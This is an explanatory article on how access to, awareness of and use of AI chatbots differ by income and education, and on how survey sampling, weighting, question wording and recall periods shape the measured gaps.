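# Unequal access to, awareness of and use of AI across income and education groups, and how surveys measure it

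## What is unequal, and why researchers expected it

People with higher incomes and more education are more likely to know about artificial intelligence (AI) tools, use them, use them often and pay for them. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 66% of upper-income adults do, compared with 49% of middle-income adults and 41% of lower-income adults.

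Researchers express such a difference in two main ways. The percentage-point gap is one group's rate minus the other's, so 66% against 41% is a gap of 25 points. The ratio is one group's rate divided by the other's, here about 1.6. The choice matters because the two measures can move in opposite directions over the life of a technology.

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, code or sound on request. Its most common form is the chatbot, a program that answers questions and carries out instructions written or spoken in everyday language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought chatbots to a mass audience.

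### From access to benefit

Before people can benefit from a chatbot, they need to have access to it, be aware of it and use it. Access means being able to use the tool, which requires a connection, a device, permission and, for paid versions, money. Awareness means having heard of AI tools and recognising AI when one meets it. Use means using the tool, whether once or every day. Benefit is what the person gains, such as time saved at work or a clearer understanding of a hospital letter, minus any harm the tool does them.

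People drop out at each step for different reasons. A cleaner with a smartphone may have access but see no use for a chatbot in the job. A clerk may know ChatGPT well but work for an employer that blocks it. The order of the steps can also vary. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so people read them without having chosen an AI tool. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read such summaries, and another 10% were not sure whether they did.

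### Income, education and occupation

A socioeconomic group is a set of people with a similar income, education or occupation. Surveys often report only one of these markers, and which one they report can change the result.

Income most directly affects what people can buy, but it is harder to measure than it seems. Pew adjusts each family's income for household size and local prices before assigning people to tiers, so $40,200 in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, counts the same as $59,100 in San Francisco. For a household of three, the lower tier ends at about $51,900 and the upper tier starts at about $155,600. Education is a better guide than income to how easily someone reads, writes and copes with unfamiliar material. Occupation largely determines whether a person spends the day on tasks a chatbot can help with, and whether an employer supplies one. Income and education don't always match, since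 a doctoral student has a lot of education but a low income, and a plumber with a thriving business may be the reverse.

Income and education can affect computer ownership, skills and use differently. *The Digital Divide as a Complex and Dynamic Phenomenon* (Van Dijk and Hacker, 2003) drew on a 1998 Dutch survey whose analysts had statistically separated the influence of factors such as income, education, age and gender. Household income was the most important factor in whether people owned a computer, but its influence shrank or disappeared for digital skills and use. Skills depended more on age and gender than on education.

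Comparisons by education can mislead because surveys commonly record the highest level a person has completed, which can put a 16-year-old still at school in the same group as a pensioner who left at 14. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, found that 47% of Czechs with low education had used generative AI in a three-month period in 2025, against 35% of all Czechs aged 16 to 74. People with low education also had a higher rate of use than the population as a whole in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The likely reason is that the low-education group includes young people who have not finished their schooling, though Watanabe did not test this.

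### Who adopts first

The basic model in this research comes from *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the American sociologist Everett Rogers. The share of people who have adopted a new product tends to follow an S-shaped curve over time. At first few people try the product, so few others see it in use. As the number of users grows, more people hear about it from someone they trust, and the curve steepens. The curve flattens when the remaining non-users are few or unwilling. Rogers sorted adopters by how early they adopted, from the "innovators", the first 2.5%, to the "laggards", the last 16%.

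Watanabe takes as a starting point two of Rogers's generalisations, that earlier adopters tend to have more years of formal education and higher social status than later ones. People with more money can more easily absorb the loss if the new thing turns out to be useless, and people with more education and wider contacts hear about it sooner. We would therefore expect a gap in chatbot use a little over three years after the release of ChatGPT, based on Rogers's account, but his account does not establish how long the gap will last.

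The curve also rests on the assumption that the product stays the same as it spreads. Van Dijk and Hacker objected that a computer with an internet connection around 2000 was very different from a computer ten years earlier, so it was unclear which product's spread the curve was supposed to describe. Chatbots present the same problem because the companies that run them keep replacing them with more capable versions.

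### The knowledge gap hypothesis

Rogers wrote about products and practices. A parallel line of research on information was more pessimistic. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that as the mass media supply a society with more information, people of higher socioeconomic status tend to acquire it faster, so the knowledge gap grows. Using education as the marker of status, they expected less educated people to learn too, but relatively less. They limited the hypothesis to public affairs and science news of general interest, so it need not hold for topics such as sports results or gardening tips.

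The researchers gave five reasons. Educated people read and understand better. They already know more, so they notice a topic when it comes up and can connect new facts to what they know. They have a wider circle of people to discuss it with. They are more likely to seek out information about it, and to accept and retain what they learn. Finally, most science and public affairs news in 1970 appeared in print, where publishers aimed it at higher-status readers and did not repeat it constantly, as advertisers repeat ads.

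Their most vivid evidence came from polls that asked Americans whether people would reach the moon. Among the college-educated, the share who thought so rose from under 20% in 1949 to over 80% in 1965. Among those with only a grade-school education, it had reached just 38% by 1965. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody had measured how much coverage the respondents saw, the question's wording varied between polls, and the college group contained more young people by 1965.

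A newspaper strike in 1959 allowed a test of the reverse prediction, that taking news away should shrink the gap. After a week without local papers, college-educated residents of the affected town scored 0.44 items higher than high-school-educated residents on an 11-item test of current events. In a nearby town whose paper still appeared, the difference was 1.08 items. But that town was smaller and better off, and there was no test from before the strike for comparison.

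Tichenor and colleagues then ran a field experiment in Minneapolis and St Paul. Interviewers asked people from a sample of 600 to read two science articles and recall what was in each. In all four comparisons, education was more closely related to understanding when the topic had already been heavily publicised. For social science articles read second, the correlation (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) was 0.28 for well-publicised topics and 0.12 for the others. For articles read first, the differences were too small to rule out chance. The results mostly fit the hypothesis, but none of the studies isolates the media as the cause. Three decades later, van Dijk and Hacker still described the evidence for the hypothesis as inconclusive.

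The reasons for expecting inequality carry over to AI more readily than the evidence does. Someone who writes fluently, knows the subject and has colleagues who share tips about chatbots starts with an advantage that a free account does not provide.

### Levels of the digital divide

When computers and the internet spread in the 1990s, "digital divide" became the name for inequality in access to them and in what people could do with them. Researchers now distinguish three levels of this divide, and *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) applies them to chatbots. The first-level divide is inequality in physical access, such as owning a computer or having a connection. The second-level divide is inequality among people with access in how often, how skilfully and for what purposes they use a technology. The third-level divide is inequality in the benefits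 and harms that result.

According to van Dijk's *Digital Divide* (2017), the sociologist Eszter Hargittai coined the term "second-level divide" in 2002, when many people believed the digital divide would close once everyone had a computer and a connection. Van Dijk and Hacker called this belief a "hardware orientation" and broadened "access" to cover four things: the motivation and confidence to begin, possession of the equipment, skills, and real opportunities for use. Motivation belonged on the list because about half of the Europeans without an internet connection in 1999 said in surveys that they did not want one.

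American figures for 1997 show a second-level divide. Among people who used a computer at home, word processing was common at every income level, done by 69% of those with family incomes under $25,000 and 76% of those with family incomes above $75,000. But 45% of the richer group used the computer to do work from home, compared with 23% of the poorer group. Games were more popular with the poorer group, by 57% to 48%. A survey that recorded only whether people used a computer would not have shown these differences.

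### Normalization and stratification

The main dispute of the internet years was whether such gaps close by themselves. Normalization is the view that gaps close as use spreads, because early buyers pay for a technology's development, prices fall, and everyone else catches up. Stratification is the view that gaps persist because groups with more money, education and contacts keep finding ways to stay ahead.

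The political scientist Pippa Norris framed the wider argument in a 2001 book. Its chapter *Understanding the Digital Divide* (Norris, 2012, online edition) contrasted optimists, who hoped the internet would reduce old inequalities, with pessimists, who feared it would deepen them, and sceptics, who thought both sides exaggerated and expected technology to adapt to society as it was. *Digital Divide* (Coppock, 2003), a review of the book, summarised her conclusion that internet use largely reflected traditional patterns of inequality. Norris also warned that studies of the subject were "blurred snapshots of a moving bullet" because it was changing so fast.

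The warning has a mathematical side. Suppose that two groups follow exactly the same S-curve and the lower-income group simply runs late. The usual formula for such a curve is p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−kt)), where p is the share using the technology, t is time measured from the curve's midpoint and k sets how steep it is. With a constant delay d, chosen so that k × d = 1, the gap develops like this:

| Stage | Higher-income group | Lower-income group | Percentage-point gap | Ratio |
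|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 4% | 6 | 2.5 |
| Middle | 62% | 38% | 24 | 1.6 |
| Late | 95% | 87% | 8 | 1.1 |

The percentage-point gap quadruples and then shrinks, while the ratio falls throughout. So under normalization, the point gap can still widen for a long time. The early figures could look much the same if the lower group were going to stall permanently at, say, 60%. DiMaggio and Cohen argued more generally, in *Information Inequality and Network Externalities*, that nobody can tell a lasting inequality from a passing one without a model of how a technology spreads.

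Van Dijk and Hacker accepted part of each position. Gaps in computer ownership had widened in the United States and the Netherlands during the 1980s and 1990s, and they agreed that these would more or less close, if only because few richer households still lacked a computer. But they expected gaps in skill and use to grow, partly because information is what economists call a positional good, one whose value depends on who else has it. News of a job opening, for example, is worth most to the person who hears it first. They also pointed out that each new technology opens gaps again. Broadband was already producing the familiar divides by income and education, in a milder form.

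The Dutch researchers whose 1998 survey Van Dijk and Hacker used interpreted it the opposite way. They found that differences in skill and use were smaller than differences in ownership, and they saw no need for the government to step in. The two groups disagreed less about the data than about whether "having a computer" would mean the same thing for everyone in twenty years' time. Van Dijk and Hacker conceded that they lacked the repeated measurements needed to show that a usage gap was growing.

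### How AI might differ from the internet

Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, infers that access may matter less for AI than it did for earlier technologies. Getting online in the 1990s meant buying a computer and paying for a connection every month, whereas anyone already online can open a chatbot on their phone, and the basic versions of the main ones are free. Skill was an obstacle too. In the Dutch survey, 36% of computer users had few or no digital skills, and 69% of those with low education did, but a chatbot takes instructions in ordinary sentences. Watanabe's comparison of 16 European countries offers some support for the inference. The median education gap in generative AI use was 29 points in 2025, against 56 points for the internet when a similar share of each population was online, although the countries where the internet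 spread earliest are largely missing from the comparison.

Each of these advantages has limits. Paid subscriptions offer stronger models and higher usage limits than free versions, so a gap in whether people use AI could become a gap in which AI they use. Van Dijk and Hacker noted that the "free" internet offers of their day came with poor service or the sale of customers' personal data. Being able to use ordinary language helps people less when the models handle their language badly. In conversations from 2024 with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot, Daepp and Slaughter found far more English in many African and Asian countries than the local population would suggest. Being good with text may remain an advantage even in one's first language, since the Dutch survey found that literacy explained who had digital skills much better than numeracy did.

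Chatbots make mistakes in fluent, confident prose, and users have to notice them. Morisco suggests that the decisive inequality may become who notices these mistakes, with more educated people questioning answers and comparing them with other sources while less educated people rely on them more directly. The argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, but it follows from one of the five reasons Tichenor and colleagues gave in 1970, that people who already know something about a topic can make better sense of what they read about it.

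The opposite outcome is also possible. A reader who couldn't follow a newspaper article in 1970 had little recourse, but a chatbot will explain the same material in simpler words as often as the reader asks. Tichenor and colleagues similarly hoped that television might be a "knowledge leveler", because it depended less on education than print did.

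## Who is surveyed: samples, weights and the people they miss

Pew's February 2026 survey used answers from 5,119 people to describe all adults in the United States. To do this, researchers define the population, find a list that covers it, select people from the list, contact them, collect answers from those who agree, weight the answers and calculate percentages. They lose people at every step before weighting, and they lose more from some groups than others. This is a particular problem for research on inequality, because some of the things that keep people from using AI, such as having no internet connection or difficulty reading, can also keep them out of a survey.

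Four surveys with very different designs show what can go wrong. Pew uses its American Trends Panel, a group of adults who have agreed to answer questions regularly. The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) is an online survey of the American labour market that economists have run since 2020. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey on the use of information and communication technologies (ICT). The US Census Bureau runs the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (the Census pulse survey), which continues the older Household Pulse Survey.

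| | Pew panel | RPS | Eurostat survey | Census pulse survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 18 and over | 18 to 64 | 16 to 74 | 18 and over |
| Source of people | Postal address file | Commercial panel of online volunteers | Mostly population registers | Census address file |
| Selection | Random | Quotas | Mostly random within subgroups | Random within subgroups |
| How people answer | Web, some by phone | Web | In person, by phone or on the web | Web, some by phone |
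| Respondents | 5,119 in February 2026 | About 5,000 a wave | Varies by country | 7,485 in June 2025 |

### Lists and selection

Pew has recruited its panel by post since 2018. Gottfried and colleagues explain that it draws households at random from a US Postal Service address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew sends each household a letter and a small payment, and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part, so that households cannot choose their most willing member. A panel like this is called a probability panel, meaning its members are randomly selected from a list that covers nearly everyone.

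The Census Bureau draws the sample for its Household Pulse Survey from its own file of about 148 million housing units. For the February 2025 wave, it sorted these units by the likely race and Hispanic origin of their residents, then sampled at random within each group, according to its *Source of the Data and Accuracy of the Household Pulse Survey*. It sampled a larger share of the units in every group except the two made up of non-Hispanic white households.

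Many European countries can select individuals directly from a state register of residents. Eurostat (2024) writes a model questionnaire each year, and national statistical offices draw the samples and do the interviewing. In Luxembourg, the *Survey on Internet use by households and individuals* draws 7,000 people over 15 at random from the national register in 2026, and nobody can take part without an official letter. Eurostat describes 332 million individuals as "surveyed" in 2023, but this must be the population the survey represents, not the number of people interviewed.

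The RPS has no such list. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the survey company Qualtrics recruits respondents from an opt-in panel of about 15 million people who signed up online to take surveys. Qualtrics receives $5.50 for each completed survey, and respondents can get 30% to 50% of that. The economists set quotas, which are targets for the mix of respondents by sex, age, race, education, income and other characteristics, and Qualtrics aims its invitations to meet them. The low cost makes it practical to run the survey every quarter and ask thousands of workers about their jobs in detail, but nobody can calculate the chance that a given American had of being in the panel.

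Age limits also affect the results. Pew found that about three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots, so a survey that stops at 64 should show a higher overall rate of use. Where older people left school earlier than younger people, that cutoff also removes many non-users from the low-education group and can make the education gap look smaller.

### From invitation to answer

Of the 5,854 panel members Pew invited in February 2026, 87% responded. That figure leaves out everyone who was lost before the survey began. The full calculation is:

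12% × 74% × 40% × 87% = 3%

Only 12% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey. Of those Pew then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active members when this survey started. The cumulative response rate of 3% is the better guide to how many people could have been in the survey but aren't.

The Census pulse survey also lost most of the households it invited. For the February 2025 wave, 17.1% of sampled households had joined the panel and 37.6% of those answered, for an overall response rate of 6.4%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *OMB Information Collection Request Supporting Statement B* for the later 2025 surveys describes a third recruitment drive since 2023, held in February 2025, which invited about 110,000 more households and drew 11,296 responses. The June 2025 survey included questions on AI. The bureau's *New Data Released From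 Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) gave its sample as about 30,000 households, all of which had already joined the panel. The data file holds 7,485 records, about a quarter of that sample but only 3.5% of the roughly 215,000 households invited over the three drives, which is close to Pew's rate.

Since March 2026, the bureau has drawn a fresh sample for each wave instead of returning to a panel. It planned for about 135,645 addresses and a response rate of 10%, according to the 2026 version of the supporting statement. Part of any difference between the 2025 and 2026 results could therefore come from the change in who answers.

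A low response rate doesn't by itself make an estimate wrong. If r is the share of people who respond, the error from nonresponse is:

error = (1 − r) × (rate among respondents − rate among nonrespondents)

If respondents and nonrespondents use AI at the same rate, the second term is zero and a survey with a 3% response rate gives the right answer. If their rates differ by 10 points, the estimate is off by 9.7 points, because 1 − r is 0.97. Researchers rarely know the rate of AI use among nonrespondents, but they can see what kinds of people are missing.

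The Census pulse survey of February 2025 underrepresented people with little education. The bureau divided the population its respondents would represent before the final adjustment by the actual population. The ratio was 0.26 for people without a high-school diploma, so the survey accounted for only about a quarter of them. It was 0.45 for people whose education ended with a high-school diploma and 1.59 for people with a bachelor's degree or more. People with a bachelor's degree or more were therefore about six times as well represented as people without a high-school diploma.

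### Weighting

Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population shares. Suppose that graduates make up 60% of a sample but 40% of the population, and that 65% of graduates and 40% of other people use AI. The unweighted estimate is:

0.60 × 65% + 0.40 × 40% = 55%

To correct it, researchers give each graduate a weight of 40/60, or 0.67, and everyone else a weight of 60/40, or 1.5. The estimate becomes:

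0.40 × 65% + 0.60 × 40% = 50%

The correction lowers the overall rate by 5 points but leaves the education gap at 25 points, because it changes how much each group counts toward the total without changing the rate of use within either group. To correct the gap, researchers have to weight on something that varies within the groups, such as age. If a survey has too many young people among its less-educated respondents, weighting by age within each level of education will lower that group's rate of use. Pew and the Census Bureau both weight on combinations of education and age for reasons like this.

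Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, calculated that weighting lowered the share of respondents reporting AI use in their household from 63.3% to 57.1% in the June 2025 wave of the Census pulse survey.

Most surveys have to match the population on many characteristics at once, usually by raking. Raking adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on the first characteristic, then on the second, which slightly worsens the match on the first, and repeats the cycle until all the characteristics match closely. Bick and colleagues rake the RPS to match the Current Population Survey (CPS), the official monthly survey of American employment, on 295 categories, including combinations of sex with education and household income.

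Raking can fail when a group has too few respondents. The Census Bureau merges any category with fewer than 30 respondents into a neighbouring one. In February 2025, raking missed some of its targets, and the weighted survey still accounted for only 73% of people without a high-school diploma and 39% of people aged 18 to 24. Very large weights cause a different problem because a few unusual respondents can move the result. Pew limits this by trimming the largest and smallest 1% of weights.

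Pew weights its sample by characteristics that include education, age, race, religion, voting and how often people use the internet, but not income. How well its income groups represent the population therefore depends on the weighting for those other characteristics.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting assumes that the people in a survey resemble the missing people in the same category. For example, non-graduates who joined an online panel represent non-graduates who did not, but they may be more at ease with technology.

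Suppose half of non-graduates are comfortable with technology, and 60% of that half use AI, compared with 20% of the other half. The true rate for non-graduates is then 40%. If three-quarters of the non-graduates in an online panel come from the comfortable half, the panel's rate will be 50%, even if the panel has the right number of non-graduates. If 65% of graduates use AI, the survey will show a gap of 15 points when the true gap is 25.

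The Census Bureau warns that the people its survey misses may differ from those it interviews in ways other than age, sex, race, Hispanic origin and education. Random selection reduces this risk but does not remove it when most people decline to take part. Pew weights its sample by frequency of internet use, which corrects for having too many heavy internet users. But if people who enjoy trying new tools are more likely to respond than others who are online equally often, this weighting can't correct for it.

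Before weighting, 32.0% of RPS respondents had household incomes of up to $50,000, compared with 23.8% in the CPS. But the RPS also had a smaller share of people whose education stopped at high school (31.1% against 36.3%) and a larger share of graduates (40.8% against 37.8%). A panel that pays a few dollars per survey evidently attracts people on low incomes, but perhaps not typical ones. If they are better educated or more used to working online than other people on low incomes, the income gap in AI use will look too small.

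### Checking the RPS against other surveys

To test the RPS, Bick and colleagues copied questions from the CPS, word for word where practical, and compared the two surveys on outcomes they had not used to choose whom to invite. The shares of workers in each industry had a correlation of 0.86 between the surveys before weighting and 0.94 after. The distribution of weekly earnings was similar, though somewhat higher at the top in the RPS. They also cite their earlier work, which found close agreement with government surveys on hours, time with the current employer and working from home. The match on occupation is less informative because the weights include occupation, which forces the weighted figures to agree.

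In the most relevant check, the share of people using ChatGPT in the RPS was close to the share in other surveys, including a 2024 Pew survey that recruited people at random by post and included those without internet access. An opt-in panel full of technology enthusiasts would probably have shown a higher share.

These comparisons are good evidence that the RPS describes American workers well and gets the overall level of AI use about right. They are weaker evidence about gaps between groups, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall rate. In the weighting example above, true rates of 65% for graduates and 40% for others gave 50% overall. A survey that found 62% and 42% would also give 50%, but its gap would be 20 points instead of 25. A proper test would compare the RPS with a probability survey separately within each education and income group, using the same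 question and the same ages.

One published check suggests that opt-in panels could also overstate inequality. Among graduates in the RPS, computing, mathematics and statistics were the degree subjects most over-represented relative to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Weighting improved the overall match on degree subject only partly, raising the correlation from 0.73 to 0.85. If graduates in these subjects use AI more than other graduates do, the RPS will overstate use among graduates and make the education gap look too large.

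### The margin of error of a gap

Even a perfectly random sample differs from the population by chance. The margin of error describes how much. If researchers repeated a survey many times, the range from one margin below the estimate to one margin above it would contain the true figure about 95% of the time. For a percentage p from a simple random sample of n people, the margin is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

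Weighting makes the margin larger, because an estimate that leans heavily on some respondents is less stable. Researchers express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would give the same precision. A common approximation, where w is each person's weight, is:

effective size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

With the weights from the earlier example, 0.67 for graduates and 1.5 for others, a sample of 600 graduates and 400 others has an effective size of 857. Weighting therefore reduces precision by the equivalent of 143 interviews. Pew's margin of error of 1.6 points for 5,119 respondents implies an effective size of about 3,750. A simple random sample of 5,119 would have had a margin of 1.4 points.

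A gap has a larger margin than either of the two rates in it, since chance affects both. The formula is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Pew's methodology does not list the number of respondents in each income group, so this example assumes an effective sample size of 1,000 in each. If 66% of the upper-income group and 41% of the lower-income group use chatbots, the gap is 25 points with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true gap would plausibly lie between 21 and 29 points. Chance could not explain a gap this large, but it might explain a 3-point difference between neighbouring income groups of the same size.

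Changes in a gap are even harder to detect. Comparing two such surveys involves four uncertain rates, which raises the margin of error to about 6 points. If the measured gap fell from 25 points one year to 21 the next, we could not tell whether the true gap had narrowed.

Readers should also check which confidence level a survey uses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) tests differences for statistical significance at the 90% level, whereas Pew reports margins at 95%. At 90% the multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96, so the gap in the example would have a margin of 3.6 points instead of 4.2. Some differences that are significant at the 90% level will therefore not be significant at 95%.

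These margins cover only sampling error, not error from nonresponse or from questions that respondents misunderstood. For an opt-in panel, they also depend on the assumption that the volunteers, after weighting, behave like a random sample.

### Small groups, other languages and people offline

Survey estimates for small groups have large margins of error. In Pew's survey, 127 people had heard or read nothing at all about AI. The effective sample size for this group was 97, so a percentage for it could be off by 10 points in either direction. Eurostat does not publish national figures based on fewer than 20 people or households, and marks those based on 20 to 49 as unreliable.

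One remedy is oversampling, which means interviewing more people from a small group than its share of the population would produce. In a proportional sample, a group that makes up 6% of adults would supply about 300 of Pew's 5,119 respondents. Pew invited every non-Hispanic Asian member of its panel, got 554 respondents, and gave each less weight so that the group would not distort the national total. The margin of error for Asian adults was still 5.6 points, which implies an effective sample size of about 300. If researchers split this group into equal halves by income, the margin of error for the gap between them would be about 11 points.

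Extra interviews don't help if some people in the group can't take part. Pew interviews in English and Spanish, and says its results for Asian adults represent English speakers only. An immigrant who speaks mainly Vietnamese or Mandarin therefore has little chance of being in the survey. If people with limited English have lower incomes and use chatbots less, leaving them out will raise the measured rate of use among low-income adults.

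People without internet access pose a similar problem, which affects the measured income gap. Suppose that 10% of lower-income adults and 1% of upper-income adults are offline and that none of them uses chatbots. If the true rates of chatbot use are 41% and 66%, an online-only survey would find about 46% and 67%. The gap would shrink from 25 points to 21 solely because the survey excluded offline adults.

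Pew interviewed 189 of its 5,119 respondents by telephone to avoid missing people who are offline. Between 2016 and mid-2024 it had run its panel entirely online and supplied tablets and data plans to members without home internet. This kept them in the survey but gave them a connection that other offline people lacked. For its 2026 waves, the Census Bureau lets people without internet access answer by phone. They generally have to make the call themselves after receiving a letter, though the bureau also planned a limited number of calls to people less likely to respond. The RPS is online only, and its quotas cannot bring in people who never joined an online panel.

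## What is asked: definitions, filters, recall periods and self-report

Two surveys can draw perfect samples from the same population and still disagree because they ask different questions. In February 2026, 49% of US adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they ever use an AI chatbot, and 24% said they use one at least once a day. Two weeks later, Ipsos (2026), polling for the research group Epoch AI, found that 8% had used AI on six or seven days of the past week. In May, *Human Purpose in Peril*, by Rainie and Anderson (2026) for Elon University, put the share who had used a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, in the past week at 65%. By August, near-daily use in the Epoch AI and Ipsos polls had risen to 19%, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*.

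| Survey | Date in 2026 | Measure | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | Ever use a chatbot | 49% |
| Pew | 17–23 February | Use a chatbot about once a day or more | 24% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | 3–6 March | Used an AI service in the past week | about 50% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | 3–6 March | Used one on 6 or 7 days of the past week | 8% |
| Elon | 14–18 May | Used a large language model in the past week | 65% |
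| Epoch AI and Ipsos | August | Use AI at least 6 days a week | 19% |

Taken at face value, the survey figures show that daily use fell by two-thirds in two weeks, and that more people used AI in a single week in May than had ever used it by February.

### How far the questions explain the figures

The difference between 24% and 8% is unlikely to come from the samples. Ipsos interviewed 2,021 people, and Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes the panel as a probability panel recruited from addresses, like Pew's.

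The questions differed much more. Pew asked chatbot users "about how often" they use one, with answers from "almost constantly" to "less often". Ipsos asked past-week AI users on how many days they had used it, and offered one day, two to five days, or six to seven. An accountant who uses ChatGPT every working day would probably tell Pew "about once a day" or more, but belongs in Ipsos's two-to-five-day group. That group contained 49% of past-week users, or about a quarter of all adults. If two-thirds of them consider themselves daily users, the difference between the two surveys disappears.

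Two-thirds is a lot, because the group includes people who used AI on only two or three days. But answers to another Ipsos question suggest people may answer Pew's question with a busy day in mind. About 19% of adults told Ipsos that on their heaviest day of the week they used AI several times or relied on it throughout the day. In Pew's survey, a similar share, 16%, said they use a chatbot several times a day or almost constantly. This would fit with many people describing only the days they use AI. A YouGov poll from April, *AI Usage poll results*, also asked how often people use AI tools, without mentioning a particular week, and 21% said daily or more.

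The figures for any use are harder to reconcile, since Ipsos found about as many people using AI in one week as Pew found using it at all. Pew asked about chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", whereas Ipsos let people tick services from a longer list. Of the Gemini users who answered a follow-up question, 47% had seen an AI-written answer at the top of Google's search results, and 39% had gone to Gemini's own website or app. Of all past-week users, 75% said they had ever typed a question or prompt to an AI service. That is about 38% of adults, close to the 34% who told Pew they use a chatbot several times a week or more.

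The 65% in May has some support from Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026), which also found 65% weekly use that month, up from 52% in February on the same probability panel. The two May surveys may not be fully independent, because Elon's 2025 survey used that panel too. Between its two readings, on 10 March, Edison added Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram, to its list, as PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* reported. This probably had a small effect, because people who use Meta AI would often have ticked something else anyway. In Elon's survey, 41% of adults had used at least two chatbots in the week.

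Gemini's weekly share in the Edison data rose from 25% to 38% over the same three months. Some of that increase may come from people learning to call Google's search summaries "Gemini", but these surveys can't show how much. The rise from 8% to 19% in near-daily use is better evidence of real growth, because both figures use the same six-day threshold. If the August sample was about as large as the March one, the margin of error for the change would be about 2 points, far less than the 11-point rise.

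### Naming products or saying "AI"

Pew also asked the same people how often they "interact with artificial intelligence", and 51% said at least about once a day, more than twice the share who use a chatbot daily. The answer options did not include "never", which may have raised the answers a little, but most of the difference must come from what people count as AI.

People do not agree on what "AI" means. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction and 7% images or videos. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) also shows how broad the term is. In November 2025, NORC, a research organisation in Chicago, asked how often people use "AI" for personal activities. 38% said never, so about 62% use it at least occasionally. That is 13 points more than the share who told Pew three months later that they ever use a chatbot.

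Broad wording could make an education gap look larger. Suppose equal shares of graduates and non-graduates use a navigation app, but only graduates know that it relies on AI. A question about "AI" would then show a gap in use where there is only a gap in knowledge. Naming products avoids this, and it helps people who have used ChatGPT but would not recognise the term "generative AI". Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the RPS defines generative AI and then names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, an image generator.

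Short lists of examples can also bias answers. Pew's main question names three chatbots, so someone who only uses Meta AI in WhatsApp might answer no. If people on lower incomes more often use assistants inside free messaging apps, a list focused on office products would undercount them. Pew partly guards against this by asking everyone about particular products, including people who have just said they don't use chatbots. In February, 14% said they use Meta AI.

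### Asking only people who have heard of chatbots

A filter is an early question that determines who gets a later one. Before 2026, Pew asked people about chatbot use only if they had heard at least a little about chatbots. In August 2024, 28% had heard nothing, so they weren't asked. Pew counted them as non-users and reported that 33% of all adults had used a chatbot.

Two changes to the survey affect the rise from 33% to 49%. In 2026 Pew dropped the filter and asked everyone, including the 13% who had heard nothing about chatbots. This could only raise the figure, since some of them may have used one without knowing the word. Pew also replaced "Have you ever used" with "Do you ever use". People who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count as users under the old wording but could easily say no to the new one, which would lower the figure. Even if a tenth of those who had heard nothing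 said yes in 2026, they would add only 1.3 points. Most of the 16-point rise must therefore be real, and it might have been larger under the old wording.

A filter does more harm when researchers leave the people it removes out of the percentage. Consider two income groups:

| | Lower income | Higher income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard of chatbots | 65% | 90% | 25 points |
| Use one, among those who have heard | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
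| Use one, among everyone | 26% | 54% | 28 points |

A report based only on people who had heard of chatbots would give a gap of 20 points instead of 28, since it would leave out those who don't use chatbots because they have never heard of them. The Angus Reid Institute's *AI questionnaire* (2025) for a Canadian survey goes further and ends the interview for anyone who has never heard of AI. The survey's percentages then exclude these people unless the institute adds them back.

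### Ever, recently or every day

The recall period, the stretch of time a question asks about, can change the result a great deal within a single survey. In November 2025, 41% of American workers in the RPS said they used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had done so at least once in the past week and 12% daily that week, according to Allen.

The choice affects gaps because groups can differ in how often they use AI even if equal shares of them use it. If a person uses AI at random moments, on average m times a week, the chance of at least one use in a period of T weeks is:

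1 − e^(−mT)

Someone who uses AI three times a week has a 95% chance of using it at least once in a one-week period and an almost 100% chance over three months. For someone who uses it about once a month (m = 0.25), the chances are 22% and 96%. Suppose that 60% of people in each of two income groups use AI. All users in the higher-income group use it three times a week, while in the lower-income group half of users do so and half use it only once a month.

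| Recall period | Higher-income group | Lower-income group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past three months | 60% | 59% | 1 point |
| Past week | 57% | 35% | 22 points |

Both rows are accurate. A question about the past three months, such as Eurostat's, comes closer to measuring who has any contact with AI, while answers to a question about the past week depend heavily on how often people use it. Surveys could easily find no gap on the first measure and a large gap on the second. The reverse is also possible, if many well-off people experiment with chatbots but few use them habitually.

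People recall their use less accurately over long periods. They forget minor uses, but they also remember older events as more recent than they were, an error called telescoping. A short period reduces both problems but misses occasional users, and it makes the result sensitive to holidays and school terms. "The past week" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the last seven days or the last calendar week. From October 2026, the questions in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) use "past 7 days" instead.

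In the same poll, the highest answer option for days of use became "5 or more", which suits people who use AI on working days. The change means the October result is not directly comparable with the 8% and 19% for six or more days.
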